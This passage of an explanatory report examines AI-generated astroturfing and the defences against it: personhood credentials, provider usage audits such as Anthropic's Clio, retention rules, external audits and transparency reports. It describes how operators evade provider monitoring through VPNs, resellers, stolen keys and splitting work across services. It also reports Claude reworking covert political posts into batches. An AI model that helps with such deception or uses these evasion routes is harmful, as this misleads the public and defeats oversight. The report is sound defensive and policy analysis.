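To stop astroturfing, a platform needs to know that two accounts belong to two different people. Whether a human was present when each account was opened matters less. Phone numbers and cards are poor evidence that accounts have different owners, because one person can have many. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) also doubt remote document checks. Software can generate a selfie of almost anyone holding a driving licence, and some people sell photos of themselves with their passports.

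A small fee adds up for an operator, who has to pay it for every account. At a dollar a month, 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 a month, ten times the one-off price of verifying them by phone on X. Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic fees for this reason. However, a dollar a month is a bigger burden for a poor user than for a government ministry running fake accounts.

Displaying an account's country, as X now does, could help readers recognise an account that poses as an American but is run from China. It would not help with the Kenyan posts praising the energy minister if the operator was in Kenya. The Cambridge researchers support such labels but note that many of the sellers they studied offer ways around them.

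Reddit announced in March 2026 that it would ask only accounts that looked automated to prove there was a human behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit would start with Face ID and passkeys, which are sign-in keys stored on a user's device. Permitted bots get a label instead, according to PPC Land (2026). Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users the check, and people whom a detector wrongly flags can clear themselves without giving their names. The check should stop an agent running unattended, but it won't stop a worker who unlocks the same phone for one fake account after another.

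### How a personhood credential works

Besides proving anonymously that its holder is a real person, a personhood credential would let a platform limit how many accounts each person opens. Adler and colleagues rely on two things that they think AI can't do: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography. Their scheme works as follows:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government, a company or a charity. The issuer checks something with an offline basis, such as a passport, a tax number or the person's body.
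2. The issuer confirms that it has not given this person a credential before, then issues one. It keeps as little identifying information as it can, and the credential expires or needs periodic renewal.
3. The holder stores the credential on a phone. When a platform asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the platform that the holder has a valid credential without showing which one.
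4. The platform receives a pseudonym that works only there. Another platform receives a different one, and the two can't match them even if they pool their records with the issuer's.
5. The platform counts how often the credential has opened an account and refuses any request above its limit.

One standard way to create the pseudonyms is to calculate

pseudonym = F(s, service, i).

Here s is a secret number on the holder's phone, F is a function that is impractical to reverse, and i numbers the holder's accounts from 1 up to the platform's limit. The proof shows that s belongs to a valid credential and that i is within the limit. If the holder tries to open account 1 twice, the same pseudonym results and the platform refuses the second attempt. If the limit is three, the holder can't produce a valid proof for a fourth account.

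In this version, a person's three accounts have unrelated pseudonyms, so a platform that bans one can't find the other two. If the platform could link them, bans would be much more effective, but it would also know that the three accounts share an owner. Somebody who keeps a professional account separate from one about an illness might reasonably object to that.

### Ten thousand accounts under a cap

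Suppose an operator wants N accounts, a platform allows k accounts per credential, and it accepts credentials from m issuers. If each person can get one credential from every issuer, the operator needs at least

people = N / (k × m).

With one issuer, an operator needs 10,000 people to get 10,000 accounts if each credential allows one account, and 2,000 people if each allows five. The table assumes that the operator pays each person $20 and that each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a journalist or the platform.

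| Accounts per credential | Issuers accepted | People needed | Payments | Chance that somebody tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | $200,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 2,000 | $40,000 | 86% |
| 1 | 3 | 3,334 | about $67,000 | 96% |
| 5 | 3 | 667 | about $13,000 | 49% |

Verifying the same number of accounts on X by phone would cost about $1,000 and involve no recruits. For an operator who does use recruits, secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money, though the recruits might not know what their accounts are for.

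Bans would also be harder for the operator to recover from. If the platform removed 2,000 accounts a month, the operator could buy phone codes to replace them for about $200. With one account per credential and bans that apply to the person, the operator would need 2,000 new people every month. A limit of five accounts per credential is weaker at the start, but if the platform links a person's accounts, it could remove all five after detecting one.

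States can get around such a cap. The province described by the ChatGPT user in the Takaichi case reportedly had 300 operators, who at five accounts each could open 1,500 without recruiting anyone. A government could also order other employees to lend their credentials. A government that issues credentials could create them for people who don't exist. A platform can refuse a government's credentials, but this shuts out real citizens who have no other issuer.

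Adler and colleagues nevertheless favour having several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over users. As a compromise, they propose limiting the number of credentials each person can hold. The drawback, as the table shows, is that accepting three issuers instead of one cuts by two-thirds the number of people an operator must recruit.

### What exists in late 2026

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. A football-sized device called an Orb photographs a person's irises. According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), the system encrypts the record so that the company can't read it, and an app later uses the phone's camera to check the holder against it. This check makes it harder to lend a credential, since handing over the phone isn't enough.

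World's sign-up figures can overstate how many people it has verified. In April 2025, the project claimed 26.1 million World IDs, but only 12.35 million people had verified theirs at an Orb, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. A year later the company reported 17.9 million sign-ups, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), with about 1.1 million in North America. This is probably the number of people verified by Orb, because Biometric Update had reported over 17 million verified people and nearly 40 million app users in February. Those 17.9 million people are about 0.2% of the world's population, so a large social network that required World ID would lock out almost everybody.

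In October 2026, World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries. Users must still visit an Orb to prove that they are unique humans (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). Zoom, Tinder and several financial firms have adopted or tested the technology, mostly to prevent fraud and impersonation. On Zoom, a badge indicates that a caller is human and is who they claim to be, whereas a personhood credential by design does not establish identity.

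None of these uses limits how many political accounts somebody can run. Reddit is considering World ID among other options. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users the site wants to check that accounts have human owners without learning who they are. But the company concedes that age-verification rules in Britain, Australia and some US states may force it to use government ID, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

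Adler and colleagues mention that the government of British Columbia already issues a similar credential, and they suggest building others on driving licences and passports. These would reach more people than Orbs do, at least in countries where most adults have a licence or passport.

### The dispute over anonymity

Many people have no official identification. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate of 850 million, and refugees may struggle to keep a credential when they move. The usual reply is that credentials can be optional and that people can choose among issuers with different requirements. An optional check is less harsh, but it can still disadvantage people who lack a credential. If most users have a badge, readers will start to wonder whether accounts without one belong to real people.

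Adler and colleagues welcome this effect for AI agents, arguing that an agent without a credential may seem to have something to hide. They acknowledge that it could also harm people, because others might dismiss their unverified posts as disinformation. An honest user without a passport would then look more like a bot than before the scheme began.

Critics of biometric systems worry about surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported investigations of World in Germany and Argentina and bans in Spain and Hong Kong. The company says it stores no personal or biometric data and that its verification information stays on the holder's phone. Good cryptography can keep an issuer from tracking where a credential is used, but it doesn't stop websites from tracking people through their browsers. A dishonest site could also ask users to upload a passport, supposedly to renew their credential, and few would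 know this was unnecessary.

Supporters can fairly argue that a credential reveals much less than a system that links every account to a legal name, such as the one Chinese authorities have proposed. It also reveals less than the document checks that Reddit may have to introduce. But on an anonymous forum where users don't have to prove anything, a credential would be a new requirement.

Dissidents face the greatest risk from these checks. A government could prevent opponents from obtaining credentials, or confiscate the devices that issue them. People who don't trust the cryptography may also keep quiet, even if it is sound. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously, which would hide a dissident's identity from readers but wouldn't help her if a hostile issuer refused to enrol her.

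A strict cap of one account per person would also stop her from opening a second account to criticise the government if she already uses her first under her own name. A limit of two or three would solve this, and an astroturfing operation would still need thousands of recruits to run 10,000 accounts.

Credentials can also be stolen or rented out. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to bots, wherever a platform sets no limit on use. Regular renewal would expose some stolen credentials, because the thief can't renew them. It does less to prevent renting, because a willing owner can turn up for every renewal. World gives some people cryptocurrency for having their irises scanned, and those who enrolled for the money may be more willing than most to rent out their credentials.

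Issuers and platforms would gain power over users. The World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its cryptocurrency in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). An issuer that profits from growth has a reason to be lenient about duplicates, so outside audits matter. Platforms could make bans permanent, which is the scheme's main attraction when the banned user runs a botnet. But if a coordination detector wrongly flags a campaigner, she could lose the only account she is allowed, so a platform that adopts credentials also needs a quick and fair appeal process.

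### Verified people and their agents

A personhood credential doesn't show who wrote a post, because its holder can paste in a model's text or give an agent full control of the account. Adler and colleagues accept this but argue that one verified account can do much less damage than hundreds that appear independent. Limiting each person to one verified account also works where text detection can't, such as when fake accounts only like and share posts that real people wrote.

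Some proposals would also give credentials to agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a person, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's new banking tools include verification for AI agents. On a social platform, such a link would let readers count 50 agents with one owner as one voice. But an operator has no reason to declare an agent that can pass as the account's human owner. Ten thousand real people who each rented out an account to the same campaign would pass all these checks, and the platform would have to detect them by how they acted together.

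## Auditing how models are used

If one customer requests all of a campaign's posts, the model's provider may easily spot the campaign, even when the posts appear on accounts rented from thousands of real people. Providers look for such customers through usage audits. Software flags suspicious requests and groups related accounts, then staff investigate and ban accounts that break the rules. Most public information about these audits comes from the companies that run them.

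### What providers keep

Retention periods limit which records investigators can examine. Users of Anthropic's consumer plans can delete a chat at any time, and the company removes it from storage within 30 days. If an automated check has flagged the chat as a breach of policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* For developers who build on its models, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

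Evidence of a campaign often arrives after a provider has deleted the relevant usage records. If a newspaper sends the provider a suspicious article three months after publication, the provider may find its watermark in the text but have no record of who requested it. Flagging suspicious use early can preserve those records, even if nobody investigates straight away.

### Flagging and grouping

Anthropic has trained its systems to detect signs that someone is planning a campaign, choosing its targets or writing its material. A classifier that scores one conversation at a time can catch a request that states a covert aim. It is much less useful against requests that look harmless individually, so providers also compare conversations.

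Clio, a system that Anthropic built for this, is the best-documented example. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done. Software records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
2. A second model converts each summary into numbers that reflect its meaning, as in TeleTwin's best detector. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups. It assigns each summary to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats.
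3. Claude reads samples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Software arranges the groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings that staff can browse.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the model leaves private details out of the summaries, and the system discards any group from too few accounts. A final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the final check and the minimum group size, which would otherwise discard a campaign run from a single account. Authorised staff can also trace results to individual accounts in these investigations.

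One investigation found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. A search for matching text would have missed some of the abuse that Clio found, because the requests had similar meanings but different wording.

Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that it can distinguish broad topics, but the test did not measure how many covert campaigns Clio would find. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that something is absent. It also can't establish what a user intends.

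Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its other classifiers. These had wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. A similar weakness in a classifier for political abuse would be serious, because many influence operations use models to translate.

Anthropic now also builds detectors based on the habits of operators it has already caught. In the main recent extension of the grouping idea, both Anthropic and OpenAI compare conversations that the provider itself doesn't store.

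### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection systems or investigations. The other two began with tips, one from OpenAI and one from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

Investigators read the flagged conversations for clues to who is behind them. Operators in Iran, where Anthropic blocks access, used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were.

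Investigators then look for the output in public. One post on X by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, matched Claude's text exactly. The French agency's invented news sites ran on shared infrastructure, which let investigators connect about 70 of them to one Claude account. An exact match is strong evidence that somebody published the text, but investigators can learn little from it about scale. Anthropic could not determine what share of the Russian outlets' output had passed through Claude.

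After identifying an operation, Anthropic bans the accounts and builds new detectors. It expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again. A detector based on one operator's habits should work best against that operator and may do little against others.

Companies also share indicators, such as website addresses and account names, so that others can search their own records. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an operation called "A2Z". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits Anthropic's public reporting with helping OpenAI link the people behind A2Z to an operation on Claude, which neither company could have done from its own records alone.

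### The Kenyan posts

After OpenAI's tip about repeat abuse of its service, Anthropic searched its own records and found a single account producing the Kenyan posts.

The operator often supplied draft posts, which Claude reworked into the batches of exactly 50. Claude sometimes packaged a batch so the operator could copy it all at once. Besides the praise for the energy minister, some posts claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

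The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands. In one case, Claude rewrote a promotional message as a series of ordinary-looking posts, with a link in every fifth one. The retail advertising suggests that the operator was a marketer who also took political work. Anthropic considered alignment with the ruling coalition plausible but found no evidence that the government was involved.

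| Question | Anthropic's records | The platform's records |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody want the posts to look spontaneous? | Yes, the instructions say so | No direct evidence |
| Did the same operator write advertisements? | Yes, with the same template | Only if the platform linked the accounts |
| Which accounts published the posts? | No record | Yes |
| Did those accounts share devices or logins? | No record | Possibly |
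| Did anybody outside the network respond? | No record | Yes, through replies and shares |

The provider and the platform could fill these gaps by comparing records, but in this case the key tip came from another provider.

### Where the records run out

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare requests made on different days. Tamkin and colleagues excluded these customers from Clio, even in safety investigations.

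In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including for customers who reach them through cloud hosts such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. On Amazon's and Google's services, the retained data stays with the host, so tracing a customer who uses several services may require records from several companies. The rule also doesn't cover the less capable Anthropic models that all nine influence operations in the September report used.

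Many businesses disliked the rule, and Anthropic has since exempted some of them while it introduces an alternative. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems will look for patterns in records that customers can keep in their own cloud storage. Any flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate. This suits a bank worried about stolen passwords. An advertising agency that sells fake grassroots support might not qualify for the scheme, but if it did, the scheme would be a poor way to catch it, because the agency would receive the warning about itself. Anthropic lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials as targets of the monitoring, and does not mention influence operations.

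OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, except that OpenAI also sees the category and severity of an alert, without the text. It can use this information to decide whether to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Zero retention never applied to those plans, so an operator with an ordinary subscription gains no new way to hide.

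Resellers also make auditing harder. If hundreds of people share one account, the provider sees their requests mixed together and may never learn which of them was writing propaganda. Clio exposed several accounts that were reselling Claude. Anthropic also found fraudulent resellers that promised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to another model, and stole customers' Anthropic credentials. A propagandist who bought this service would leave no record at Anthropic, and anyone using the stolen credentials would appear in its records as the victim. In one hacking case, an intruder used a stolen key for an AI service for about three weeks.

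An operator can also divide the work among companies. Claude can't generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator had it write at least 1,500 image prompts and probably took them to another provider. That provider might have seen only the prompts, without the false headlines. No provider has a record of work done on a privately run open-weight model.

Even with complete records, auditors can't always tell deception from ordinary work. Marketing agencies often need dozens of short posts in different voices, and the Kenyan operator's political requests followed the same template as the advertisements. Policy changes also make removal counts hard to compare over time. Before the 2024 US elections, most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed after Clio runs was general campaigning, which its policy then prohibited. The current policy allows much of this campaigning, so a fall in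 removals since 2024 would not show that deception had become rarer.

### What a random audit can show

An auditor might try to measure abuse by choosing accounts at random. Suppose she reviews 10,000 accounts and finds no abuse. If a share *p* of all accounts is abusive, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

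p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or about 3 in 10,000.

A provider with 100 million accounts could therefore still have 30,000 abusive ones, enough for about 1,000 operations the size of the Bangladeshi one, which had 29 accounts. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every abusive account she reviews. If she recognises only half, the bound doubles to 60,000.

The bound is inversely proportional to the sample size. Lowering it to 100 accounts would require a clean sample of 3 million. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing them would take 750,000 hours, or about 375 years of full-time work.

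Software makes reading conversations much cheaper. A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024, so summarising one conversation from each of 3 million accounts would have cost about $1,500. But if the software wrongly flagged one account in 1,000, people would have to check about 3,000 innocent accounts. The auditor would also need to know how many abusive accounts the software had missed. A single conversation may not reveal much about an account.

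Targeted search is a far better way to catch operators than random sampling. If 1,000 of 100 million accounts were abusive, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. An investigator who starts from a tip, a known template or a cluster of similar requests can skip nearly all the innocent accounts.

Targeted search can't measure how common abuse is. If it finds 400 abusive accounts, the total could be 500 or 30,000. If it finds 800 the following year, abuse may have doubled, or the provider may have hired more investigators. The accounts it finds also tend to resemble those that investigators already knew to look for.

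A provider can combine the two methods by taking a random sample of the accounts that its search did not flag. Suppose the search flags 100,000 accounts and reviewers confirm that 400 are abusive. If 10,000 random accounts from the remaining 99.9 million are all clean, the total number of abusive accounts is probably between 400 and about 30,400. This range is too wide to show whether abuse is rising, but it gives an upper limit, which the count of 400 does not.

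### Bringing in outside auditors

An independent audit tests whether a provider's monitoring finds abuse as well as the provider claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such audits as rigorous checks by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information, and includes deliberate misuse among the risks that auditors should cover.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Depending on the level, auditors could examine a model's internals, read governance records and interview staff. Companies now usually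 negotiate access case by case and can strongly influence what an assessor examines and publishes.

For influence operations, the most informative test would probably be a mock campaign. The auditor would run one on the provider's service without warning the monitoring team, keep the output off public platforms, and record whether anybody noticed. Because she knows which accounts belong to the test, she can measure how many the provider misses, which she couldn't do from the provider's list of bans alone. She could also reopen a sample of old cases to see whether the provider had banned innocent customers. However, mock campaigns can only imitate methods the auditor has thought of.

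*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing an audit.

Some lawmakers want to make audits compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require them for large developers of advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Among the state laws on such models in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's requires third-party audits, according to a June comparison by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), written when the Illinois bill was still awaiting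 the governor's signature.

These audits may barely cover propaganda. The text of the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "critical safety incident" as one involving stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control or models that deceive their developers. A campaign that used a thousand fake citizens to praise a minister would not normally meet that definition. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed audit system could neglect the harms that most affect people. Auditors have little reason to spend time on influence operations if neither the contract nor the law mentions them.

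Independence is another difficulty, because the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and looking for other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks, reasonably, who will audit the auditors, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance services.

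### Who gets to read the conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, work and politics. A system that can find 50 accounts working on a covert campaign could also find a group of dissidents planning a protest. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it removes the privacy protections that would hide the dissidents.

Anthropic responds that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results of these investigations, and that it doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a Clio group. For the models covered by its 30-day rule, reviewers normally need a reason, such as an automated flag, to open a conversation, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. These rules are sensible, but users have to trust the company to follow them, so it would be good for an outside auditor to check the access logs.

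Summaries reduce the need to read conversations, but they can still leak private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the groups that Clio produced from 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that mathematical privacy guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can be extracted from summaries like Clio's.

Giving auditors access means more people might see private conversations. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team view sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI summarise what is too sensitive to share. The first option is better for checking a disputed ban, because a summary may leave out the detail that would clear the customer. Neither option helps much when the provider itself can't read the conversations. OpenAI's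 new system prevents its staff from opening a flagged customer's conversations, so an auditor could check the decision only if the customer agreed to share them. Mock campaigns avoid most of these problems because the auditors write the conversations themselves.

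## What companies publish about misuse

People who can't see a company's records have to rely on what it chooses to publish. A transparency report is a company's public account of the abuse it found and how it responded. Google lists dozens of influence operations every quarter and gives each a sentence or two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describe fewer cases at much greater length.

### Who publishes what

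Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) has 94 entries for April and May. In a typical one, Google reports removing 41 YouTube channels linked to Ghana that posted in English in support of a Ghanaian party. Almost half the entries name no country of origin, and one describes the channels only as supporting and criticising the Philippine government. The entries don't name the channels, give their audience or mention AI. The number of channels in Google's long-running investigation of a Chinese network rose from 1,763 in April to 5,090 in May, but this may be because Google found more of the network, not because the network grew.

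Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, mostly covers the first half of the year. For each network, Meta gives the number of accounts and pages it removed, their follower counts and usually any spending on advertisements. One operation run from Israel had 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It had about 248,000 followers on Instagram and spent around $100 on advertisements. Meta also posts indicators on GitHub.

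| Company | How often it reports | Account numbers | Indicators | Rating of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several times a year since February 2024 | None in its June and August 2026 reports | Some account names, websites and hashtags | Usually a Breakout category |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025, then September 2026 | Usually the number of Claude accounts | Lists of websites and accounts | Breakout category for eight of nine cases |
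| Meta | Quarterly until May 2025, now twice a year | Accounts, pages and followers for each network | Files on GitHub | None |
| Google | Quarterly | Channels, blogs or websites for each campaign | None in the bulletin | None |

Meta announced in August 2025 that it was changing its report's format, and published the next one that December. With two reports a year, the public may not learn until August about a network that Meta removed in January.

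TikTok began a separate report on influence operations in 2024 and said it might publish cases sooner after acting on them, according to The Boston Globe (2024). TechBriefly's *No more secrets TikTok's full disclosure on influence groups* (2024) describes entries that give the number of accounts, their followers and the network's aim. The entries covered 15 operations and 3,001 accounts in the first four months of that year. NATO StratCom COE singles out TikTok for the detail it publishes, and says it was the only platform to engage directly with the results of the centre's experiment with bought engagement.

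Microsoft published a series of reports on Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations before the 2024 US election. Twitter, now X, released public archives of posts from state-backed operations, the last in 2021. Researchers used these archives to test coordination detectors.

Developers of open-weight models can't report on copies that people run privately, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, also run hosted chatbots and could report misuse of those. ChatGPT and Claude appear in many published cases partly because OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse and report it, so a lack of cases about another model doesn't show that propagandists avoid it.

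### What a reader can learn from one case

A provider's case report can show what a user asked for and, if investigators found the model's output in public, where it appeared. Readers usually can't check the provider's conclusion about who the user was, because it depends on private records such as login details and conversations.

Companies also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report and that they aren't typical. It rated one of the influence operations in the report Category One on the Breakout Scale, three Category Two, three Category Three and one Category Four. Those ratings can't show how far an average operation spreads. Every network in Meta's report used some generative AI, and Meta concludes that the technology has become "near-standard" in influence operations. This may well be true, but the evidence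 covers only the networks that Meta caught and decided to describe.

The number of accounts that investigators searched is also unknown. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and hacking as well as propaganda. That is about two a month. Readers can't tell whether such networks are rare or whether OpenAI finds only a small share of them.

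Claims of success need particular care. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI warned that its main evidence of a romance scam's impact was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which it couldn't verify. Influence operators' reports to their clients, such as the figures from the platform aimed at Malaysia, need the same caution. Activity on a platform can also mislead. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", that often used ChatGPT to write both a post and the comments replying to it.

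The number of accounts removed is a poor guide to an operation's audience. In Meta's report, a network run from France and Spain had 38 accounts and pages, and about 184,200 people followed the pages. Another, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, had 88 accounts and about 500 followers. Even follower counts can include an operation's own fake accounts.

Totals can also mix different kinds of abuse. The South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections* reports that TikTok shut down three covert networks and removed more than a million fake or spam accounts. Most of those accounts may have had nothing to do with politics.

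### The campaigns about data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's June 2026 report covers criticism of OpenAI's own industry, which raises an awkward question about how companies choose cases. In "Data Center Bandwagon", ChatGPT users probably in China used fictitious Americans to complain about electricity bills. In "Tech and Tariffs", another group, also probably in China, produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They told ChatGPT to depict President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping.

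OpenAI connected the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign to X accounts claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, a claim OpenAI called "entirely false". None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. But they reposted material from the campaign, and accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. This is reasonable evidence of coordination. X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the post, so readers now depend largely on OpenAI's screenshots.

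OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One. It didn't rate "Data Center Bandwagon" separately, but found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. It didn't say how many ChatGPT accounts it had banned in either case. It attributed "Data Center Bandwagon" to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments but didn't name the company, so outsiders can't investigate it.

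OpenAI said it published the findings to help companies, governments and the public recognise and disrupt foreign manipulation of legitimate debates. It argued that the campaigns mattered, even though they had not visibly changed public opinion, because they showed Chinese operators testing messages opposing AI infrastructure. It compared them with earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth companies, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had documented.

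OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in linking opposition to them with China. The low rating alone doesn't show that this interest influenced its decision to publish, since Anthropic also published a Category One case, the Kenyan posts. Knowing whether OpenAI had found similar campaigns on other subjects and left them out would be more revealing.

Others quickly used the report in the argument over data centres. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted that it would fuel Republicans' and AI supporters' claims of foreign meddling. FDD, a Washington think tank, cited the report in its brief *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) and called data centres "a ripe topic for foreign interference".

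WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that right-wing officials and data-centre investors were increasingly claiming that the Chinese government funded and influenced protests. The experts WIRED interviewed doubted the funding claims and thought any foreign interference was probably just adding to existing tensions. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) also reports that independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin.

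OpenAI's evidence concerns fake accounts and doesn't support the claim that China paid protesters. Ben Nimmo, who wrote the report, told CyberScoop that the operation was trying to manipulate "a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate". He and WIRED's experts seem to agree that the opposition is real. But when OpenAI republished the case on its own page, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), it described the operators' tactics in detail and omitted the finding that the campaign hardly spread, which made its findings easier to misuse.

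### The International Burke Institute

Outsiders could check more of OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Russian operators who told ChatGPT to hide clues to their origin. The operators were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

OpenAI reviewed 36 articles linked to experts on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the sample, but if the sample was random, the true share of copied articles was probably between 81% and 99%. It also gave examples that anyone could compare with the originals. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the Burke Institute's site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science.

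Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) investigated the site for Fortune in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. One listed author learned that the site was using her name only when Fortune contacted her. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told him she had no association with the institute. The site also listed experts who had died before its founding. After OpenAI published its findings, the site changed the migration article's author to Kate Hooper, one of its actual authors. Quiroz-Gutierrez slightly overstates one finding when he writes that the site misattributed all 34 articles, since OpenAI says that some were misattributed.

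The institute responded to coverage in the French newspaper Le Monde by insisting it was a legitimate think tank. It argued that other people's use of its publications did not prove cooperation, funding or a shared purpose. This is a fair point about the ChatGPT accounts, because Russians could promote an institute without running it. OpenAI couldn't determine how the operators were related to the institute or to a handful of people in Israel who may have represented it. But the institute's argument doesn't explain the copied articles or the experts who never agreed to appear.

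Copied articles are strong evidence that the site misled its readers, but they don't show that Russians ran it. The evidence for that is weaker and mostly private. One public clue is an article that calls Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which suggests that the article was translated from one of them, but doesn't identify the translator.

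Meta went further than OpenAI and described the institute as the operation's own creation. It removed seven Facebook accounts, nine pages and eight Instagram accounts, and linked them to people in Russia. Meta's investigation began with information from OpenAI, so the two companies' conclusions are not entirely independent. But Meta could examine its own records, including about $6,400 in advertising payments made in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, so its agreement adds some support, although the public can't see those records either.

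The two companies' figures suggest different reach for the operation. Meta counted about 200 followers for the pages and another 200 for the Instagram accounts. OpenAI found Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each and put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. But only some of those channels mentioned the institute, and only occasionally, so their followers shouldn't count as its audience.

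### Figures that would make reports comparable

Six figures would make it easier to compare companies and track changes over time. Current reports on influence operations give few of them.

| Figure | Who gives it now |
|---|---|
| Accounts reviewed | None of the four companies |
| Accounts banned | Meta and Google, and usually Anthropic |
| Appeals upheld | None of the four |
| Time from first misuse to detection | None of the four |
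| Source of the first lead | Anthropic for every case, Meta for some, and Google for three of its 94 entries for April and May |
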